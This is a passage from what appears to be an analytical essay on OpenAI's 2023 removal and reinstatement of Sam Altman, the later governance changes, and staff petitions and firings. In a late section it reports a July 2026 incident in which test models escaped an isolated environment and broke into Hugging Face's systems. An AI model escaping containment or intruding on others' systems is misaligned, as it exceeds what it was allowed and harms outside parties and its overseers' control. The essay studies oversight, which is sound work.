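Much of Sutskever's memo was second-hand. He wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out as its head for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Lightcap, and he did not ask Lightcap about it. Murati also told him that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, and he did not ask Brockman. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion on GPT-4 Turbo Altman had supposedly misreported. He admitted in his deposition that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed a safety review. In the memo he suggested people the directors might talk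 to, including Bob McGrew, a senior research executive, but he recalled no discussion with the other directors about approaching them. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

These gaps do not show the allegations were false, and Murati has since confirmed several of them. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "not always" after a long pause, according to Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026). She also testified that he had misstated the legal team's position on the safety review. Toner said the independent directors had also spoken to Murati, so they were not relying on Sutskever's memo alone.

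Interviews with the other witnesses would probably have strengthened the board's case. They would also have given the directors something to show people, because an outside lawyer's summary of findings is much easier to publish than a colleague's private messages. The directors could have put Altman on leave while a lawyer carried out the interviews. Staff would then have had to accept only a delay, not a final judgment on evidence they had never seen.

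### Silence after the vote

The directors voted one by one on a 15-minute video call on Thursday afternoon, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. When they told Altman the next day, he asked how he could help and promised to support an interim chief executive, but within hours he was fighting the decision. The directors had no agreement ready that would have held him to that promise.

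The directors then refused to give details to the people whose cooperation they needed. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers about why they had acted, and thought there might have been some "jealousies". "It was amateur city, as far as I was concerned," he told the jury, according to Courthouse News. Although he was defending a $13 billion investment, and Microsoft was ready by Saturday night to set up a subsidiary for Altman, his complaint matches what OpenAI's own executives were saying.

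*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at one meeting the executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or else the executive team would quit. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Her reply may have been legally defensible, but it was a disastrous thing to tell people who had spent years building the company. In December 2023, Fortune reported Toner's account that an OpenAI lawyer had told her she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately, because the dismissal might bring the company down.

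Lightcap's email to staff, which ruled out "malfeasance", did further damage. A chief executive can mislead his board without breaking the law or stealing anything, so the directors could have had good reason to act even if Lightcap was right, but employees had no way of knowing whether they did. On Sunday the directors said in a second statement that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they again gave no examples.

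### The talks with Anthropic

The directors also spent part of the weekend considering a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, probably on the Saturday, and that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled that they were excited by the idea, but practical obstacles ended the talks. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner disputes his version.

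OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to suggest a connection between Toner and Anthropic. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and so had Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. In October 2023 Toner had also published the paper that angered Altman, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. None of this shows that the directors dismissed Altman to hand the company to a rival. By Sutskever's account, the merger came up only after the dismissal, which he had voted for, and he hated the idea of merging. The merger talks are better evidence that the directors had no settled plan for running OpenAI without Altman, because with such a plan they would have had little reason to discuss giving its leadership to a competitor a day or two after dismissing him.

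### Murati's part in the removal and the return

The directors had a successor in Murati, but they had misjudged her. She had been criticising Altman's management for at least a year. In a September 2022 document that she apparently shared with him, she wrote that "constant panic" at the company was creating "chaos and churn". She told the court that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Mowshowitz, again following Hagey, writes that Altman responded to her criticism by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, and stopped only when Murati said she would not take her feedback to the board.

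Murati took it to the board anyway, and the directors counted on her support. They also kept quiet about their evidence, partly because so much of it had come from her. Mowshowitz points out that this cannot explain why they did not give Murati herself their reasons when they asked her to take over. They had done so by Sunday night. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she texted Altman, "They've walked me through all the reasons". But she had already declared her support for Altman the day before.

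Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself by telling her team that her conversations with the directors had helped persuade them to remove Altman. Toner said Murati instead waited to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own support could influence the outcome.

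Murati, by contrast, called her concerns "completely management related" and said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and lead more clearly. She testified that the board's process was neither transparent nor trustworthy, and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She had also pressed the directors for a fuller justification. This seems odd, since she had supplied so much of their evidence, unless she thought her complaints called for a reprimand, or new limits on how Altman managed people, and the directors took them as support for dismissing him. Sutskever's testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman for a long time makes this harder to believe. Her messages are even harder to reconcile with reluctant neutrality. She was the first person to sign the staff letter, and she later told Microsoft's Kevin Scott that Sutskever had joined "our petition".

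Whatever Mira Murati's motives, the directors could have asked her before they voted whether she would defend a dismissal in front of the staff. She already knew about most of the allegations, so she would have learned little new from the question.

### Why the directors kept the plan secret

Consulting people in advance would have carried a serious risk that Altman would find out and block his dismissal, which took the votes of four of the six directors. If the independent directors had told Nadella, Thrive and a few executives a week ahead, one of them could have warned him. He could then have tried to win back one of the four, most plausibly Sutskever, who had worked with him for years. Winning back one would have split the board three to three and stopped the dismissal. Winning back two would have given Altman four votes, enough under the 2017 bylaws to remove a director immediately and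 without giving a reason.

This arithmetic also explains why the alleged lie about McCauley alarmed the directors so much. Toner was already vulnerable because of her paper. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported her leaving. If he had believed McCauley wanted her to go too, he would have counted himself, McCauley, Altman and Brockman as four votes for removing her.

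However, once the directors had acted, they no longer risked losing the vote. Field reports that all four signed a document terminating Altman's employment on Thursday 16 November. If they had also removed Altman and Brockman from the board by then, as the bylaws' written procedure required, only the four of them were left, and any three could have outvoted a fourth who changed sides. They did not tell Altman until Friday noon, so they had most of a day to call Nadella and the main investors, and Altman could no longer have stopped them by rearranging the board. The fear of losing their majority explains why they said nothing before the vote, but not why they said so little from Friday to Sunday.

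A simple model shows when consulting people before the vote would have been worth the risk. Let *s* be the chance that a surprise dismissal holds, *h* the chance that a well-prepared one holds, and *q* the chance that the preparations stay secret. If a leak always ends the attempt, the directors should consult people when

*qh* > *s*

Suppose each person the board consults has a 10 per cent chance of telling Altman, so that the chance he has not been told after *n* conversations is *q* = 0.9ⁿ. If the board thinks a surprise dismissal has an 80 per cent chance of holding and a prepared one 90 per cent, *q* must be above 0.89, so it can tell at most one person. If it thinks the chances are 10 and 50 per cent, *q* need only be above 0.2, so it can tell up to 15.

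OpenAI's directors told only one executive, Murati, beforehand. That would have been sensible if staff were likely to accept the decision, and Sutskever had expected them not to feel strongly either way. The directors were therefore secretive partly because they misread the staff. In one respect, the model makes consultation look better than it was, because it treats everyone as equally likely to leak, when Microsoft and Thrive had much stronger reasons than most people to warn Altman. But a leak would not have left the directors much worse off than failure did, since three of the four lost their seats anyway.

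### Preparations that needed no warning

The directors could have made several preparations without telling anyone new. The easiest was to write a fuller statement. Of the seven allegations in the table, only the one about the legal department depended on Murati's screenshots. The directors could have described the others from their own knowledge, with dates, without mentioning her. They may have feared that Altman would sue, but a lawyer could have checked the wording in advance.

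It is less certain that a fuller statement would have persuaded the staff. ChatGPT had made the company famous, so employees might not have minded much that the directors learned of it late, and they could have seen the quarrel over who said what about Toner as ordinary boardroom politics. The claims about safety approvals were more serious, because employees could see that they concerned the company's purpose. Even sceptical employees would have had something specific to weigh against Lightcap's email, and Altman would have had to answer particular charges.

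A committed successor would probably have mattered more. Nadella's first public statement supported Murati, so for a few hours the board's choice had the backing of OpenAI's largest investor. Murati could have built on that by telling employees that she shared the directors' concerns and intended to stay. If she had refused to do this before the removal, the directors could have looked quietly for someone else. They found Emmett Shear in a weekend, but by then Murati was describing him to Altman as a "rando twitch guy" and the staff were in revolt.

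The tender offer was the hardest problem. The directors could have waited until it closed in early December, when employees who had sold their shares would have had less to lose. But waiting would have given Altman more time to work on removing Toner, and investors would have paid up to $1 billion for shares in a company whose directors were secretly planning to dismiss its chief executive. Thrive would have had a much stronger lawsuit than the ones it was considering. It would have been more honest to act when they did, announce that OpenAI still wanted the sale to go ahead, and call Thrive at once to discuss the price. Thrive could still have refused, and might well have done so, since it began fighting the board within hours.

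Preparation could not have prevented every loss either. Three senior researchers resigned on the first evening, without waiting long for an explanation. But Murati's public support and a detailed statement would have given the directors a reasonable chance, rather than almost none, of keeping Microsoft neutral and much of the staff at work for a few weeks. The removal would still have been risky, because employees' money would have been at stake and other companies would have wanted to hire them.

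### Whether the later disclosures changed minds

If staff and investors had backed Altman only because the board would not explain itself, some of them might have turned against him once they knew the reasons. They have had several opportunities since. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner told a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had stopped believing Altman and had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Hagey published her account in 2025, and Sutskever gave his deposition that October. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes an April 2026 New Yorker article in which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The trial opened later that month.

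No comparable staff letter against Altman is known to have followed any of these. Some senior people left, including Murati, who resigned in September 2024 along with two leading research executives (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*). She later testified that after his return Altman had kept telling people what they wanted to hear. But people leave companies for many reasons, and they left individually, with no shared demand.

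Investors were even less troubled. OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion around the time Hagey's account appeared, and by the trial it was worth $852 billion, almost ten times as much as in the 2023 tender offer. Investors who knew about the allegations were evidently still willing to invest.

All this counts somewhat against the handling reading, on which a good explanation would have made the removal acceptable. But it is a poor test, because people who would accept a well-explained dismissal may still be unwilling to campaign for one. In November 2023, staff and investors had to respond to a dismissal that had already happened. When the reasons came out, Altman was firmly in post, a new board had commissioned a law firm's review and kept him, and there was no proposal for staff or investors to support, even if they believed every allegation.

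Many of the employees most likely to sympathise with the old board had also left, and new employees had joined knowing that Altman had survived. Those who stayed held equity that had risen enormously in value, so they had more to lose from another crisis than in 2023. The reasons for the removal also came out piecemeal over two and a half years, mostly from former directors defending their own decision or through a competitor's lawyers.

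Suppose the later lack of open revolt was 95 per cent likely if staff would have rejected even a well-explained dismissal, and 80 per cent likely if they would have accepted one. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance of rejection at about 54 per cent. These figures are invented, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that would make the lack of revolt decisive evidence.

Murati and Sutskever are a better test, because they knew most of the reasons for the removal in November 2023, when their choices could still affect the outcome. Both still sided with Altman within four days of the vote. They later said they had feared OpenAI would collapse, and a longer public statement would have eased that fear only if it had persuaded enough of their colleagues to stay.

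## How much of the check survived Altman's return

When Altman returned, the board could still dismiss him. The agreement that reinstated him changed who sat on the board and placed some limits on him, but most of those had ended by March 2024.

### The terms of the reinstatement

Altman and Bret Taylor, the new chair, set out the terms in messages to staff that OpenAI published on 29 November 2023. Of the board's six members two weeks earlier, only D'Angelo remained. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, who had voted with him to remove Altman, gave up their seats, and Altman and Brockman did not get theirs back. The staff letter had demanded that every director resign, so keeping D'Angelo was a partial win for the old board.

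Losing his board seat limited Altman's power. A chief executive who is also a director can vote on new directors, on inquiries into his own conduct and, unless he steps aside, on his own dismissal. Altman had no such vote from 21 November 2023 until he rejoined the board 108 days later, on 8 March 2024. No other executive sat on the board during that time.

Brockman's loss of his board seat has lasted much longer. OpenAI's *Our structure* does not list him as a director, and OpenAI has not named him among the directors it has added since. But he gained influence without a seat, and by August 2026 he was running the company's daily operations, according to a report in The Verge that Parekh (2026) summarised in *AI*.

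The third limit was a review of recent events, which Taylor promised an independent committee of the board would oversee. The review put Altman's conduct under outside examination for about three months.

The published terms did not restrict what Altman could do as chief executive. He needed no new approvals to hire people, spend money or release products, and he served no trial period. Murati went back to being chief technology officer, and Microsoft's new board observer had no vote.

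### The WilmerHale investigation

Taylor and Larry Summers were the committee that oversaw the review. They interviewed several law firms and on 8 December 2023 hired WilmerHale to examine the events surrounding the removal. By OpenAI's account, the firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They looked into complaints about management that the old board had received, and other issues they found themselves.

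WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because very little short of a crime would oblige a board to dismiss a successful chief executive. OpenAI's bylaws let the board dismiss an officer without cause, so a dismissal could be lawful, and even wise, without being obligatory.

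The lawyers also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November had accurately recounted its decision and its reasons, meaning that the directors acted because they thought Altman had not been candid with them. OpenAI published no finding on whether the directors were right, or on any of the particular incidents that McCauley and Toner later described under oath.

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, and said it had not arisen from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This seems to conflict with the directors' later testimony, since several of their allegations involved safety reviews. Both accounts can be true if the directors objected to what Altman had told them about those reviews and did not think the products were dangerous.

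The lawyers criticized the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Yet Taylor told reporters that the review had also "concluded the board acted in good faith" (OODAloop, 2024), which OpenAI left out of its written summary.

That summary is about 400 words long, and OpenAI never published anything longer. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in 2026 that many employees and executives had expected a written report. Altman told them that new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved in the matter disputed this.

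The committee was also in an awkward position because Taylor and Summers had joined the board through the agreement that reinstated Altman, and the board had rehired him 17 days before it hired the lawyers. A finding that he had to go would have reopened the crisis that their appointment had helped to end. This does not mean that they steered the result, and some of the published findings are unfavorable to Altman. But a review is weaker evidence of exoneration when it begins after the decision it is meant to inform.

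The board announced the findings and Altman's return as a director on the same day (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). Taylor said the decision to back Altman and Brockman was unanimous, so D'Angelo, one of the three directors at that point, must have supported it.

OpenAI added three other directors that day: Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Altman was now the only executive on a board of seven, whereas executives had held half the seats before the crisis.

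### The safety committee and the 2025 restructuring

In May 2024 OpenAI created a committee to advise the board on safety, and put Altman on it. Roth's *OpenAI has a new safety team* described him as leading it alongside D'Angelo and Seligman. By mid-September, The Verge reported, Altman had left the committee and the board had given it the power to delay releases. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, now called the Safety and Security Committee.

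The nonprofit nearly lost its power over the company. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the effort to restructure OpenAI back to Altman's removal and return. The plan that OpenAI announced in December 2024 would have put the business under a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have concentrated on charitable work in fields such as health and education. It would have had no more say over the company than any minority shareholder, so its board could not have removed Altman even if it had been willing to face another revolt.

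State officials stopped this part of the plan. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of charities, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Both then set conditions before letting the restructuring go ahead in October 2025.

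The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out those conditions most fully. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, and the committee's chair cannot be a director of the company.

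The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to give up control or change the company's mission. The agreement does not mention the chief executive, so it does not protect Altman from dismissal or set out how a board should dismiss him.

In exchange, the Foundation gave up full control over the company's management and its reserved right to govern AGI, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain. The Foundation can choose directors, and decisions on safety and security need its approval, but the company's own board decides other business.

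The restructuring also let shareholders remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, a power they lacked in 2023, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. Assuming one vote per share, Microsoft would need about 84 per cent of the employees' and other investors' votes to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement. The power is weak, but it gives investors and employees a lawful way to punish directors who act against a chief executive they like.

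### The two boards in late 2026

The Foundation has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Altman is on both boards and is the only executive on either. If both boards decide by simple majority, five votes on the company's board would be enough to dismiss him, and six on the Foundation's would be enough to replace the company's directors. To block a dismissal, Altman needed two allies among the other five directors in November 2023, and would now need four among the other eight on the company's board.

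By this measure the board's position is stronger, because one appointment or one director changing sides is less likely to decide who has control than when six people were evenly split. But a larger group is harder to organise in secret. At least one more director would have to agree in advance than in 2023, and none would have as strong a personal stake in the dispute as Sutskever had.

In 2023, the independent directors considered a board seat for Paul Christiano, a researcher who had led OpenAI's work on alignment from 2017 to 2021. He did not join until September 2026, about six weeks before the attorneys general's deadline, when OpenAI was legally required to add a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. Kolter is the other. The OpenAI Foundation also put Christiano on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer at the company.

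Kolter and Christiano could not replace the company's board by themselves. They would need four more votes on the Foundation's board, all from people who also sit on the company's board. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, who doubted that such directors could easily put the charity first and said it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

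Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. Both banks are OpenAI customers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company and OpenAI commercial partner.

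*OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment published a year after the restructuring, adds that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. The assessment treats these ties as self-dealing, which they don't prove. But a director whose business benefits from OpenAI has more to lose from a fight with its chief executive than Toner or McCauley had.

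### What it cost to act against Altman

Toner and McCauley lost their board seats and any formal influence over OpenAI. They had no equity to lose, and investors did not file the lawsuits they had threatened, but the two had to defend their decision in public and under oath for two and a half years. Taylor's statement that they had acted in good faith gave them some protection, though probably few people noticed it.

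D'Angelo lost almost nothing by voting to remove Altman. He took part in the negotiations that reversed the decision and still sits on both boards. His case suggests that a director can keep their seat after a failed dismissal by remaining acceptable to the other side. That may involve supporting the CEO, since within four months D'Angelo had joined a unanimous endorsement of Altman.

Altman announced that Sutskever would leave the board, but wrote that he harboured "zero ill will" towards him and hoped they would keep working together. Sutskever left OpenAI the following May and co-founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

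Voting against Altman did not cost him his fortune. At the 2026 trial he put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, compared with the $4 billion or so that Heath inferred for the time of the removal. OpenAI's valuation rose almost tenfold in between, far more than the value of his stake, so he may have sold some shares, new investment may have diluted his holding, or the earlier figure may be too high.

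Sutskever stayed rich because OpenAI survived. If the directors had held out and the staff had left, his shares might have become worthless. An executive with a large stake who votes to remove a popular chief executive may therefore lose more money if the removal stands than if it is reversed.

Murati kept her job at first. Unlike Sutskever, she had not voted for the removal, and she had sided with Altman sooner. Altman's message of 29 November praised her as "an incredible leader". She resigned in 2024 and then founded an AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

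A future executive might conclude from these cases that complaining privately is safer than voting to remove a chief executive, and that changing sides early is safer than changing late. An outside director with no equity might reasonably conclude that such a vote would probably mean losing a board seat and some reputation, which a conscientious person could accept. Less encouragingly, none of the people who took these losses got a different chief executive in return.

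Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and these five people were unusual. Sutskever and Murati were among the most sought-after people in their field and could raise money for new companies whatever Altman thought of them. An ordinary engineer or lesser-known executive who helped a board build a case against its CEO could not count on being able to do the same.

### Which powers anyone has used since

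If oversight became stronger after November 2023, the boards' treatment of Altman should show some sign of it. The table compares the three kinds of check.

| Check | November 2023 | Late 2026 | Known use since Altman's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Any director could inspect the charity's records | Directors remain able to order an inquiry, and the safety committee's chair receives everything the company's board is told about safety | The WilmerHale review |
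| Block | The nonprofit's board could overrule any decision | The Foundation's safety committee can halt releases and must approve safety and security decisions | Two formal requests to delay models |
| Remove | Four votes out of six | Five votes out of nine on the company's board, or six out of 11 on the Foundation's to replace that board | None |

The evidence of blocking comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony weakens an October 2025 criticism by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the company.

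Kolter's testimony is the best available evidence that part of the check works. Stokel-Walker notes that under OpenAI's safety policy, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A delay at the committee's request therefore does constrain Altman. But Kolter did not say which models were delayed or for how long. The lack of pushback may mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for what management was willing to give. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what would happen if Altman strongly objected.

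An incident in July 2026 raised further doubts. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the safety committee.

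The power to halt a release would not have helped, because the models had not been released. The committee's wider authority over safety practices might have helped, but only if its members had known enough to use it. They are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee may have formal authority over safety without much real authority.

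As far as is known, the board has not opened a second inquiry into Altman or considered dismissing him. He may have given the directors no reason to, and they may also have had disagreements with him in private. But former colleagues testified at the trial that he had misled them, which gave the directors an obvious occasion to look again, and OpenAI announced no new review. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson saw "little chance of another dramatic termination", pointing out that the directors were under more pressure to deliver returns to investors (Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*).

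Musk's lawsuit could also have led to Altman's removal from the board, but the jury's verdict of 18 May 2026 ended that possibility without settling whether Altman deserved to stay. Even if Musk had won, the result would have shown what a court could do to a chief executive and very little about whether OpenAI's directors could supervise one.

The accountability reading is therefore about half right. OpenAI's directors now answer to two attorneys general under a detailed agreement, executives no longer hold half the board seats, and a committee without Altman on it has delayed releases. But state officials secured the most important of these protections, not the investors or employees who reversed his removal. The latest scrutiny of Altman has also come from outside the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a House committee is investigating his business dealings, and ten state attorneys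 general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine them before OpenAI goes public.

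## What AI company staff and investors have done since

OpenAI's employees brought Altman back in five days. Six months later, in May 2024, some of them and their former colleagues got his management to back down in about a week over the papers OpenAI asked people to sign when they left.

### The exit agreements

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox. Her report, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, described an agreement that banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. OpenAI had tied these terms to vested equity, which employees have already earned, so anyone who spoke out risked losing shares that might be worth millions of dollars.

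Altman apologised. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he "did not know this was happening" but should have. Within days Vox obtained more documents, which Gizmodo reported were signed by Altman and other senior executives. The signatures do not prove that Altman knew, because a chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later told a court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about it.

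According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI gave way on 23 May and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also removed the ban on criticising the company from future exit papers and released most former employees from it. The exceptions were those whom OpenAI had promised not to criticise in return.

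Employees had raised concerns about the agreements, but they did not need to threaten a mass resignation to get them changed. Bad publicity and a complaint that almost everyone at the company could share were enough. The agreements threatened the equity of people who left, and every employee expects to leave one day. Because employees had their own equity to protect, their success is weak evidence that they wanted more supervision of Altman, although it did make supervision easier by freeing people to talk.

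Until May 2024, the agreements gave former employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet, even if they regretted signing the staff letter or shared Sutskever's complaints about Altman. Their silence in the months after the crisis is therefore not evidence that they approved of Altman.

### Who asked for more oversight

Twelve days after OpenAI backed down, current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that custom corporate governance structures would not overcome those incentives. Toner and McCauley had reached much the same conclusion from their experience on OpenAI's board.

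The signers asked companies to let staff criticise them over risks, and not to punish people who went public after other channels failed. They also wanted an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Such a channel would strengthen the power to investigate, the mildest kind of check. OpenAI had set up an anonymous hotline in March 2024, but the signers wanted anonymity that employees could verify and a way to report concerns outside the company as well.

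Eight former and five current employees signed. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees. Six withheld their names, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

The four signatures on the June 2024 letter can't be compared directly with the 747 from employees who called for Altman's return in November 2023, because signing was risky in 2024, while in 2023 the risk was in refusing. If one sympathetic employee in five was willing to take the risk of signing in 2024, the four signatures represent 20 people. If only one in 50 was, they represent 200. We can't tell from the letter which figure is right.

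Former employees were bolder, and in April 2025 twelve of them asked, under their own names, to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying the mission that had drawn them to it. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that most had worked on AI safety or policy. They included Rosie Campbell, who testified at the trial a year later. Markov wrote in his declaration that OpenAI's charter had attracted idealistic staff "while providing no real check" on the company's growth. The judge did not let them file the brief.

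Markov had taken a job at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, which is some reason for caution. But he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. Because he was arguing against his own financial interest, he is more convincing than someone who signed a letter that protected theirs.

Less than two weeks later, nine former employees and more than 20 other people signed the *Not For Private Gain* letter, which urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from ending the nonprofit's control. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, lists five people who had also joined the brief. Altogether, 16 former OpenAI employees joined the brief, the April letter or both.

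Those 16 people were defending the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, which had been the legal basis for the dismissal that staff overturned in 2023. They got much of what they asked for when the attorneys general intervened. It is hard to know how much the former employees contributed, because the attorneys general had their own lawyers and Delaware had opened its review six months before the letter appeared. But unlike the four directors, the former employees had found an authority that could resist a threat by staff to resign.

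No current employee signed either the brief or the April letter. This fits the punishment reading, under which few staff would protest when the company weakened a check. It fits the pressure reading just as well, because any current employee who signed would have been opposing a plan that OpenAI's funding partly depended on.

### A petition that the companies supported

A much larger group of staff, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The signers warned that AI might soon accelerate its own development beyond anyone's ability to control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that development.

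The statement's signers asked for the means to slow AI development, and several added comments in their own names calling for a slowdown. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) goes further than the text by describing the statement as a request to slow down.

About a third of the signatures, 394, came from OpenAI employees. They included Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned on the night the board removed Altman and was now the company's chief scientist. Senior people at other companies also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

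Signing carried little risk at OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies publicly supported the effort as it gathered signatures, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, published an objection on the same day, arguing that talk of AI doom and centralised regulation was the greater danger. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed anyway. Zhao was probably too valuable to punish, but his signature shows that some senior staff will publicly disagree with a chief executive.

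The petition is good evidence that hundreds of OpenAI's employees want someone to be able to restrain AI development, but much weaker evidence that they want someone to be able to restrain Altman. If a government slowed every company at once, each chief executive would stay in place and none would lose ground to a competitor. An employee could therefore sign to protect the public and still want OpenAI's leadership to stay the same.

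### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, had coined the term "pacing" that the petition used. About two months after the petition appeared, OpenAI dismissed her and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Both men had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI systems that OpenAI had brought in to examine the break-in.

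OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for a "breach of trust". According to an Associated Press report by Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told NPR in a statement that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator.

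The researchers replied in a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that oversee or advise on safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking a story about models that are harder to monitor, and said they had stayed within the norms of their jobs. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that the problem was how he communicated with METR.

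Balesni gave a similar account. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The letter says he had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with other companies, in coordination with OpenAI directors and senior executives. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had opened an executive's email. She said that the executive had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that she had reported the mistake within minutes.

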